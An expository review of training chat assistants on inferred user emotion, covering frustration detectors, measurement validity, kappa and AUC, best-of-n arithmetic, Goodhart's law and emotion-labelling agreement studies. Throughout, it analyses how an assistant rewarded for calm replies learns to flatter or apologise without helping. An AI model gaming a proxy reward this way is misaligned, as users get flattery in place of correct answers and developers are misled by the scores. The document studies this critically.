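# Inferred User Emotion as a Training Signal for Conversational AI

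## What it means to train an assistant on inferred emotion

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from scores that rate their answers. The scores usually come from people paid to compare answers, from other AI models, or from users who press a rating button. Inferred emotion is another possible source. Software estimates from a user's words, voice, face or clicks whether they are frustrated, confused, bored or pleased, and the developer turns the estimate into a score. Researchers call such software an affect detector. "Affect" is broader than "emotion". Psychologists disagree on whether confusion, for example, is an emotion, so D’Mello and Jensen prefer the term "affective state" in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, a survey of the educational research.

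Suppose a student asks an assistant to continue a number sequence and replies to its answer, "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". From this reply, a detector estimates a probability of 0.8 that the student is frustrated. The developer subtracts this from 1 to get the answer's reward, 0.2, which is the number that training tries to increase. If the student had written "ok thank you!", the detector might have returned 0.05, and the reward would have been 0.95. The numbers are invented, but undergraduates wrote both messages, which *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces.

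Some recent systems come close to training on inferred emotion. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on the user's next message and falls when the user expresses dissatisfaction or has to repeat a preference. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model grades the user's reaction at 100, 80, 20 or 0, but only if a separate check finds that the reaction is a clear verdict. Sarcasm, silence, and thanks for the effort rather than the result do not qualify, so a bare "ok thank you!" might well receive no reward.

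### From a score to a changed assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a reward changes a model. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The model gets no information about why a response scored well. If answers that open with an apology happen to get calmer replies, apologies will become more common, whether or not the sequences are correct.

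During training, the model writes answers that no user has seen, so the detector has no reply to score. Developers commonly use a reward model, a second model that predicts from the conversation and the answer alone how a user would react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes one trained on a million examples to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message. A reward model for the student's case would predict the detector's output, which is itself a guess about a feeling, so the assistant would inherit errors from both the reward model and the detector.

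Emotion is rarely the only reward, and the way a developer combines it with the others matters a good deal. Ferreira and Lefèvre, in *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning*, worked out an early and careful version for a system that gives tourist information. The system lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 for reaching the user's goal. To this they added a social reward,

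R = γψ(s′) − ψ(s),

where ψ rates from −1 to 1 how well the dialogue is going for the user, s and s′ are the situations before and after a turn, and γ is a discount factor of 0.95. If ψ rises from 0.5 to 1, the bonus is 0.95 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.45. Because the formula pays only for changes, the bonuses largely cancel over a whole dialogue, and the best strategy for the task stays the best, or nearly so. The social signal speeds up learning without changing what there is to learn. (The signals were simulated from the progress of the dialogue; no real user smiled or frowned.) The reward in the student's case has no such protection, since low frustration is the goal itself. Nor does the heart predictor at Meta, to which Han and colleagues gave a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

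A developer can also use the same score to compare or monitor versions of an assistant without training on it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported on leaked code that appears to scan messages to Anthropic's coding assistant for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, called the result a product health metric that does not alter the model's responses. Han and colleagues used their heart predictor both as a reward and for evaluation. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. An error in the score can mislead people who use it for evaluation, but it does more harm in a reward because the assistant will learn to exploit it. A developer can easily move from one use to the other, and Miranda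 Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in the Scientific American article that signals collected for one purpose can end up being used for others.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback comes from what the user does while working on the task. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted what users write into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Tone, hesitation and leaving the conversation are also implicit. The distinction is not always clear. Han and colleagues call a heart reaction "implicit", although the user has to press and hold the message to select it.

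Implicit feedback is attractive because there is much more of it than explicit feedback. About 0.1% of messages in Meta's assistant receive a heart. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and adds that those who do tend to hold extreme opinions. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, more than half contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. Wang and colleagues also report more negative than positive feedback in a set of about 89,000 conversations, 12% of which were labelled as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction.

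Every reply carries some tone, but many answers never get a reply. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users contributed to in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. In 63% of them, the user wrote only once. Those users may have got what they wanted or given up. It is hard to tell why users leave, even in a narrow service. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied a deployed system that books appointments and directs users to departments. The study rejected hang-ups as a label because people also hang up for reasons other than frustration, and frustrated people sometimes stay. A model rewarded according to the user's next message therefore learns from the conversations that continued, which are probably not typical of the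 rest.

### How a detector is built

Detectors take four main kinds of input: text, voice, face, and logged actions such as clicks, pauses and requests for hints. Developers usually build them the same way for all four. D'Mello and Jensen describe a clear example of this method from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor for schools.

Trained observers sat in school computer labs while 229 students worked, and recorded who seemed bored, frustrated, confused or absorbed, following a protocol called BROMP. The researchers then extracted features from the tutor's logs, such as performance on problems, hint requests and response times. Using the observers' records as labels, they fitted a model for each state that separated, for example, bored moments from all others. They tested the models on students whose data they hadn't used for fitting. Other researchers have done the same with video,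 using software that measures facial movements such as a raised brow or tightened lips. Their detectors worked only when the software could find a face, which was 65% of the time.

For text, a large language model can now replace the fitting step. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues described frustration in a prompt and asked the model for a yes or no on each conversation. They still needed human labels to measure how well this worked. It did far better than the company's keyword list, which never raised a false alarm but found only 1% of the frustrated conversations. GPT-4o, given no examples, found 96%, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

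The last step, testing on people held out from the fitting, is easy to get slightly wrong. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 online workers as they read answers from language models, and predicted which of two answers each worker preferred. (Preference is not emotion, but the method is the same.) Text alone gave 55% accuracy, barely above chance, and adding the mouse and gaze features raised it to 64%. However, the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the parts they later tested on. The safer figure is 61%, the accuracy with every feature left in.

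### Two measures: kappa and AUC

Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If each labeller marks 10% of replies as frustrated at random, they will agree on 82% of replies, nearly all of which both marked as calm, and kappa will be 0. If they agree on 91%, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, kappa is 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had three in-house experts judge whether each user was frustrated, and the experts' agreement was 0.48 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

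AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a detector ranks cases. For frustration, it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen frustrated reply higher than a randomly chosen calm one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Older tutoring papers report A′, which is nearly the same measure. On unseen students, the ASSISTments detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.68 for the four affective states, so they ranked about two pairs in three correctly.

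AUC doesn't account for how rare a state is, so it can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that catches 80% of frustrated replies and wrongly flags 20% of calm ones would have a respectable AUC of around 0.8 or higher. But if 50 replies in 1,000 are frustrated, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. If it were used as a reward, most of the answers it penalized would not have frustrated anyone.

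### Feeling, showing, scoring and helping

It is easy to confuse four separate facts: what the student feels, what their message shows, what the detector outputs, and whether the answer helped.

D'Mello and Jensen hold that nobody can measure an affective state directly. Researchers infer it from behaviour, bodily signals and context, and the same state looks different in different situations and cultures. Some people also show very little emotion. Users of the booking system typed or spoke about three words at a time, and their frustration was evident mainly from context and from their having to repeat themselves.

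A detector can also miss emotion that a person does show. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), a speech emotion classifier labelled 82% of clips in a frustrated voice as neutral, compared with 85% of clips in a neutral voice. The frustrated clips had higher measured vocal arousal, but the difference seldom changed the label. Other detectors respond to the wrong speaker. When Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave sentiment classifiers whole conversations, the system's own apologies outweighed the user's expressions of frustration. An assistant trained on such a score could change its reward by apologising more or less often, without any change in the user.

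The gap between showing and being helped seems to me the widest of these, to judge by Potts and Sudhof's count.

Potts and Sudhof had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, label their 100,000 conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. That share falls to 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once, which are the only ones a reply-based reward can use. The exact figures deserve some caution because a model judged what counts as failure, but it is a familiar pattern for an assistant to give a wrong answer confidently and for the user to accept it. If a student copies down the wrong number and types "ok thank you!", the reward is 0.95.

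A user's emotion can also be a poor guide to whether the response was good. Another student in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* objected, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The irritation in the message does not show whether the friend was right. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with improper requests.

Users' reactions can still be useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the offending answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without; the smaller one managed 53% and 26%. Where only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the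 smaller, so the complaints provided information that automatic grading missed. The resolution rates are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on real conversations (kappa 0.24). More importantly, the models in this experiment read the complaint, whereas a frustration score reduces "its a differnt sequence" to 0.2 and loses the information about what to fix.

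### Three questions and a precedent

The case for rewarding an assistant on inferred emotion depends on three things that researchers can test. The first is construct validity, or whether the score measures the user's emotion rather than something correlated with it, such as curt typing. The second is whether the labels used to train the detector are reliable, so that a second observer, or the users themselves, would have given the same ones. The third is whether the detector stays accurate for people unlike those it was trained on, who may differ in age, language or culture.

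Tutoring systems offer the longest record on all three. Researchers have built detectors from logs, faces and speech, tested them on unseen students, and collected labels from both observers and students; one project gathered 133,966 self-reports from 69,174 users of an algebra platform. They also have an independent measure of whether the person was helped, which chat logs usually lack. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study that ran the ASSISTments detectors on the logs of 1,393 other students and compared the results with standardised test scores. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 in absolute value.

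Some tutors have also acted on the detectors' output. Affective AutoTutor, which teaches subjects such as physics through conversation, responds to signs of boredom, confusion and frustration with encouragement and a change of expression on its animated face. It follows rules and does not learn to lower the detector's score. Training would constantly push an assistant to lower that score, so a detector good enough for a tutor may still be too weak to serve as a reward.

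## What theory requires of a score used as a reward

Psychologists who write tests have long faced a version of the developer's problem. They can't check an anxiety test by observing a person's anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to support a test without such a check, and called the unobservable attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that differences in its scores reflect differences in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers should try to state that degree instead of declaring a test "valid".

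Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with other explanations, such as academic ambition. So they add that the test correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. That pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. They called the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations its nomological network. One might expect frustration, for example, to rise with repeated failure, fall once the problem is solved, and have little to do with whether someone uses capital letters.

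A detector's accuracy on held-out labels is only one piece of this evidence, and the labels may be poor. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The rating is based on a sample of behaviour, much as a test score is, and there is no special reason to treat it as the truth. The same is true of an observer's label that a student is frustrated.

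Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this tradition to evaluating generative AI and distinguish four levels. For frustration, the background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition tied to observable signs, perhaps "displeasure at a blocked goal, shown by complaints and repeated requests". The instruments are the labelling instructions and the classifier, and the measurement is the classifier's output, such as 0.8. Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instruments, so labellers have to rely on their own understanding. One labeller will count a polite repeated request as frustration while another will require angry words, and a larger dataset won't settle which of them is right.

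### Two ways to be wrong, and what follows from them

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to construct validity. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a text-based frustration detector does when users give up in silence. It can also be too broad and pick up something else, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, as when the detector responds to curt typing. This variance is reliable, so a curt typist will get a high frustration score every time.

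*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes checks that can expose these faults. One is whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct. Agreement can mislead if the other measures share the fault, since two text detectors that both react to curtness will tend to agree. Another check is whether the score is unaffected by things it shouldn't measure. A developer could test this by running the detector on curt messages from people who say they are content.

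Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, describe the check most relevant to training, which is whether coaching that raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual functioning also improves their schoolwork. If it does, the test has validity, but if the pupils only get better at taking tests, it has little. Rewarding an assistant for low frustration scores amounts to coaching it for the detector. Students may then reply more calmly without doing any better on their sequences, or they may improve at both. The developer can't tell which will happen from correlations measured before the training.

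Messick also treated the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American school districts that judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The scores affected resources and jobs and encouraged teaching to the test. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a health-care model that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients the model picked for extra help.

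For Messick, bad consequences count against a score's validity only if they come from one of the two faults above. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that even this mixes up two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. I doubt the dispute matters much for a reward, because a developer needs both kinds of support. Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting the use need not overturn the interpretation. A frustration detector could therefore be a good research instrument even if it is a bad reward.

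### The chain from a message to a benefit

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposes writing out the reasoning from a score to a decision and then testing its most doubtful assumptions. In its example, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or remedial algebra. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, that the cutoff is sensible and, less obviously, that the remedial course works. The test could measure algebra well and still be useless for placement if the calculus teacher covers the algebra in class.

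The same exercise for the student who wrote "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence" gives five inferences.

| Inference | In the student's case | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the message to the emotion it shows | The message expresses frustration | The student always types like this, and the detector is reacting to the style |
| From the emotion shown to the emotion felt | The student feels frustrated | The student is calmly correcting a mistake; someone else is furious but polite |
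| From the emotion felt to its cause | The assistant's answer caused it | The student slept badly or hates the homework |
| From the cause to the benefit | The answer that frustrated the student also failed to help | The answer was a hint, which annoyed the student but taught them something |
| From the benefit to the reward | Training for calmer replies will make answers more helpful | The assistant learns to apologise or flatter, and its answers are still wrong |

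The first four inferences may well hold here, since the student says the answer is about the wrong sequence. For a detector to work as a reward, they have to hold in most conversations, including those that end in "ok thank you!".

Each inference needs its own kind of evidence. Self-reports are evidence of what the student felt. A developer can separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the student's earlier mood by randomly assigning students to one of two versions of the answer. Bad moods will then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in average frustration must come from the answers or from chance. Without random assignment, moods can distort the reward. If students who ask about statistics tend to arrive annoyed, an assistant may learn to steer conversations away from statistics. To find out whether the student benefited, the developer needs evidence other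 than the reply, such as whether the student can continue a new sequence unaided.

Kane says that the argument is no stronger than its weakest links, and some invented numbers show what this means for a detector. Suppose the detector's score correlates at 0.8 with the emotion shown, which correlates at 0.7 with the emotion felt. The felt emotion correlates at 0.6 with how frustrating the answer was, and that correlates at 0.5 with the lack of benefit. If the relationships are linear and each quantity depends only on the next one in the chain, the correlations multiply:

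0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.17.

A detector that identified the shown emotion perfectly would raise this only to 0.21. Better classifiers mostly improve the first inference, which is already the strongest in this example.

### Random error and systematic error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to AI judges, connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. If someone measures a person many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting more profiles makes the estimated average more precise but still too high.

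Suppose a frustration score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each conversation. The error of an average over N independent conversations has a standard deviation of 0.3/√N, which is 0.03 for 100 conversations and 0.003 for 10,000. If the detector also adds 0.1 whenever a user types curtly, the average for curt typists will be 0.1 too high however many conversations are included. Errors that differ between groups of people are also systematic, so averaging over more conversations does not remove them.

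Repeating the measurement doesn't always reveal which kind of error is present. Many classifiers return the same number each time they process the same message, so they repeat any mistake they make about it.

Random error also weakens correlations. The standard formula for this, known as attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

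Suppose students' frustration has a true correlation of −0.6 with how much they learned. If the reliability is 0.5 for the frustration detector and 0.8 for the quiz that measures learning, the developer will observe a correlation of −0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ −0.38.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a low correlation noise could explain. The weakest correlation between the ASSISTments detectors and standardised test scores was 0.09. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.9 (a guess, for illustration), the true correlation would be 0.09/√(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13, so noise would not be the main reason the correlation was low. The formula assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. If an AI judge decides whether the student learned anything by reading the same "ok thank you!" that the detector scored, both may be wrong in the same direction, and the observed correlation can be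 higher than the true one.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

The difference between the two kinds of error matters more once a developer selects answers by their scores. A simple way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the score is

S = 0.5T + F + e,

where T is how much the answer benefits the student, F is how flattering it is, and e is noise such as the student's mood. The three are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A higher S means a calmer or happier reply. The weights are invented, and they make flattery twice as important to the score as benefit.

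The variances of independent quantities add, after squaring the weights. The variance of S is therefore 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25, and its standard deviation is 1.5. The covariance of T with S is 0.5 and that of F with S is 1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlations:

- T with S: 0.5/1.5 = 0.33
- F with S: 1/1.5 = 0.67

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. When two normal quantities have a correlation of r, an answer that is one standard deviation above average on S is, on average, r standard deviations above average on T. This gives a general rule for the best of 16:

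gain in T = correlation of T with S × 1.77.

Choosing by S therefore raises benefit by 0.33 × 1.77 = 0.59 standard deviations and flattery by 0.67 × 1.77 = 1.18. Noise also rises by 1.18, because the winning answer was partly lucky in which student received it. The winner scores 1.5 × 1.77 = 2.65 points above average on S. Benefit contributes only 0.29 of those points (half of 0.59), or one ninth.

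Suppose the developer shows every answer to so many students that e disappears when their scores are averaged. The variance of S falls to 1.25 and its standard deviation to 1.12. The correlations rise to 0.5/1.12 = 0.45 for benefit and 1/1.12 = 0.89 for flattery, and the gains rise to 0.79 and 1.58. (The attenuation formula gives the same result, since the original score had a reliability of 1.25/2.25 = 0.56, and 0.45 × √0.56 = 0.33.) The students now get more benefit and more flattery from each selected answer, still in a ratio of one to two, because averaging removes random error but not flattery, which is a systematic part of the score.

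Cronbach and Meehl suggested a way to estimate how serious such a problem is. If a test correlates with something irrelevant by definition, the squared correlation is the minimum share of the test's reliable variance that is irrelevant. Here the correlation is 0.89 and its square is about 0.8, so flattery accounts for at least about 80% of the averaged score's reliable variance. A developer with a decent independent measure of flattery could run this check on real data.

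The example generously assumes that flattering answers are as helpful as others. If flattery and benefit instead have a correlation of −0.6 across the 16 answers, the covariance of T with S becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The same steps then give a change in benefit of −0.14 standard deviations, so the developer would have done better to pick an answer at random. Without the noise, the loss grows to 0.22 standard deviations, so a more reliable score makes things worse here. Choosing the highest-scoring answer reduces benefit on average whenever the correlation is below −0.5.

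The rule gives a gain of 0.30 standard deviations for the invented chain of inferences, which has a correlation of 0.17. That gain may be worth having if nothing harmful comes with it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning it takes the form of over-optimisation, where a developer trains a model to increase a proxy (a score that stands in for the real goal) and past some point the real goal suffers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as beginning only where raising the proxy lowers the true reward. The original best-of-16 example doesn't meet that definition because benefit still rises, though much less than the score suggests.

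Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they substituted scores from a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and called these scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

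It went up at first and then down, while the proxy's score kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured how far the optimised model's answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

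Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Selecting from more answers than that would make the chosen answers worse.

Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger assistant did not noticeably worsen the problem. The models were small by today's standards, and the gold reward was also a model, so the exact values of α and β probably don't carry over to people. The rise and fall in gold reward has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, found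 that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus such noise, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy. The same mathematics applies to the best-of-16 example, where flattery and noise together make up the error. A decline needs another cause, such as the link between flattery and poor answers in the less generous version. The proxy may also work for ordinary answers but fail for the strange ones that optimisation finds. Or the correlation between calm replies and good answers may not be causal, so an apology can produce a calm reply without a good answer.

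Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, later studied training with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They proved that if the reward's error is light-tailed, so that extreme errors are very rare, relaxing the penalty can lead to models of arbitrarily high real usefulness. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that it is occasionally enormous, some models get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model.

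Suppose, as a rough illustration of why the penalty fails, that a flaw in the detector gives a certain odd answer a score of a million. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average. Its other 999 answers can stay the same, so it has hardly moved from its starting point and the penalty is small.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, though the researchers warn that future sources of reward may not be. The frustration reward in the student's case lies between 0 and 1, which rules out very large errors. That protection is lost if the developer uses the detector's raw output as the reward, before converting it to a probability, because raw outputs often have no upper limit. Even with a limit, flattery can still produce errors of ordinary size across the whole range from 0 to 1.

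### When a weak signal can still help

Defenders of emotion rewards can fairly argue that every reward is a proxy and that a weak one is better than none, since choosing by S raised benefit by 0.59 standard deviations. They can also argue that developers could combine S with better signals or optimise it only a little. Both arguments can be right under certain conditions.

Suppose the developer also gives each student a short quiz, with a score of Q = T + u, where u is independent noise with a variance of 1. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the quiz alone raises benefit by 1.25 standard deviations and leaves flattery unchanged. The emotion score can be added in different amounts:

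| How the developer chooses among 16 answers | Gain in benefit | Gain in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion score S alone | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Quiz Q alone | 1.25 | 0 |
| Q + 0.25S | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Q + S | 1.16 | 0.77 |

The best weight here is 0.25, and it helps only slightly. With equal weights, the emotion score does harm. The score helps more when the quiz is poor. If the variance of u is 9, the quiz alone gives a gain of 0.56, and adding S at the best weight raises the gain to 0.77 but also increases flattery by 0.82. The developer can't find the right weight from the emotion score alone and needs a separate measure of benefit for at least some conversations.

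The signals also need to have different faults. The quiz helps because flattery doesn't affect it. A helpfulness score from a reward model that scores flattery highly would add to the problem, even if it looked like an independent check. Ferreira and Lefèvre's method, which rewards only changes in the social signal, largely avoids having to choose weights. But it needs a separate reward for completing the task, and someone has to be able to tell when the task is complete.

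Limiting optimisation helps when the harm grows faster than the benefit, for instance if a little flattery is harmless and a lot is not, or when the proxy fails only for unusual answers. Gao and colleagues' curves follow this pattern, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the gain. In the best-of-16 example, limiting optimisation doesn't change the ratio of benefit to flattery. The best of 4 answers gains 0.34 in benefit and 0.69 in flattery, still one to two.

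The peak is hard to locate. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at the same distance from the original model, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. They could see the peak because the gold reward was a model they could run as often as they liked, but it didn't show in the proxy's score. A developer who trains on frustration would have to keep testing some students on new sequences during training, and stop training when those results stop improving, even if the replies are still getting calmer.

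## Studies of agreement on what a user feels

If two observers often disagree about whether a student is frustrated, a detector that copies one observer's labels will often disagree with the other's. Researchers have measured this disagreement in tutoring sessions, in classrooms and on social media. In the most useful studies, they also asked the people being observed what they felt.

### The AutoTutor study

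In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006) had 28 undergraduates work for 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a conversational tutor whose later version responded to emotion. The tutor asked hard questions about computers and drew out the answers with hints and prompts. The researchers recorded each student's face and screen.

Right afterwards, the students watched their own recordings and judged what they had felt. The playback stopped every 20 seconds, and the students chose from boredom, confusion, flow (absorbed interest), frustration, delight, surprise and neutral. They could also mark an emotion between stops. A week later, each student returned and judged another student's session in the same way. Two research assistants with extensive training in tutorial dialogue and the Facial Action Coding System, Paul Ekman's method of breaking expressions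 into small facial movements, also judged every session separately.

The kappas for each pair of judges were:

| Pair | All judgements | 20-second stops | Moments the judges chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Student and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Student and trained judge 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Peer and trained judge 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
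| The two trained judges | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Peers did hardly better than chance at matching the student's own account. The trained judges did somewhat better, but they agreed with each other far more than with the student. At the moments they chose for themselves, their agreement rose to 0.71, while agreement with the student reached only 0.24 and 0.31. Even the untrained peers matched the trained judges at these moments about as well as the students did. (The figures for chosen moments rest on 78 to 180 judgements per pair, compared with about 2,500 at the regular stops.)

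If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and the two judges differed only by random error, each judge's labels would correlate at √0.71 = 0.84 with whatever both judges were picking up. The students' labels would then have to correlate with it at only 0.29 to 0.37 to produce the observed agreement of 0.24 and 0.31 with the judges. So either the judges shared a systematic error, perhaps from their training, or the students' reports were poor, or the judges and students were measuring different things. Graesser and colleagues did not claim to know whether the learner or the expert should be the gold standard, and suggested that combining both might be the most defensible. The students gave their labels after the session while looking at video of their own faces, so those labels were not pure reports of feeling either.

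### Scoring every turn or only the salient ones

Scoring every message is like judging emotion at the 20-second stops, where the judges marked 37% of moments as neutral, 21% as confusion, 19% as flow and 17% as boredom. Delight, frustration and surprise together made up 6.5%. At the moments the judges chose themselves, confusion accounted for 38%, and delight and frustration for 19% each. Most ordinary turns therefore contain little of the frustration or delight that a reward would depend on.

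A little arithmetic shows what the low kappas would do to a reward. If two people each apply a label to a share p of replies, the probability that the second applies it to a reply the first has labelled is

p + κ(1 − p).

If the student and the judge each mark 10% of replies as frustrated, a kappa of 0.12, roughly the figure for students and trained judges at the regular stops, means the student would confirm 21% of the judge's frustration labels, compared with 10% by chance. At 0.31, the best figure for a student and a judge, the student would confirm 38%. If training penalized every answer the judge labeled as frustrating, more than 60% of the penalties would then fall on answers that the student did not report as frustrating. The study's kappas cover all seven states, so agreement on frustration alone may be higher or lower.

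*Learning through Discernment* scores only the salient turns, which should give cleaner labels. But the reward then does not reflect the feelings of quiet users, such as a student who is mildly lost and never produces a salient moment.

Asking about every moment has a different drawback, which is that people may choose labels that only approximate what they felt. In Anindho and Blanchard (2026), *Identifying and Modeling Epistemic Emotions in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, people watched recordings of their own group work and reported their states, sometimes spontaneously and sometimes when prompted. The overall frequencies were similar, but participants reported confusion more often when they volunteered a label and tended to report lower-energy states when prompted. The researchers suspect that prompted participants were using the available labels to approximate something like "neutral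 but engaged". A detector that must label every turn might learn from many such approximations.

### BROMP and agreement between observers

The Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP), the protocol behind the ASSISTments detectors, is a way of collecting labels live in a classroom, where observers have no video to pause. Researchers first used it in 2004, according to *BROMP*, a short history by one of its developers, and training manuals followed in 2012 and 2015.

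The observer watches students in a fixed order, so that one expressive child does not attract all the attention. For each student, the observer records the first affective state they see, usually boredom, confusion, engaged concentration, delight or frustration, and may take up to 20 seconds to interpret it from the context. An app stores each label with the time, so researchers can match it to the software's logs. If a student is clearly upset about a classmate and not about the software, the observer skips them. This partly addresses a problem that a text detector usually can't solve, which is telling whether the assistant caused the emotion.

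Before collecting data, an observer must reach a kappa above 0.6 with a trainer. By the formula above, if both mark a state 5% of the time and agree on it at exactly 0.6, the trainer would confirm 62% of the observer's labels for it. This is much better agreement than any between students and judges in the AutoTutor study, but many labels for rare states would still be disputed. In a new country, a BROMP developer works out a coding scheme with two local observers, who must then agree with each other rather than with someone certified in the United States.

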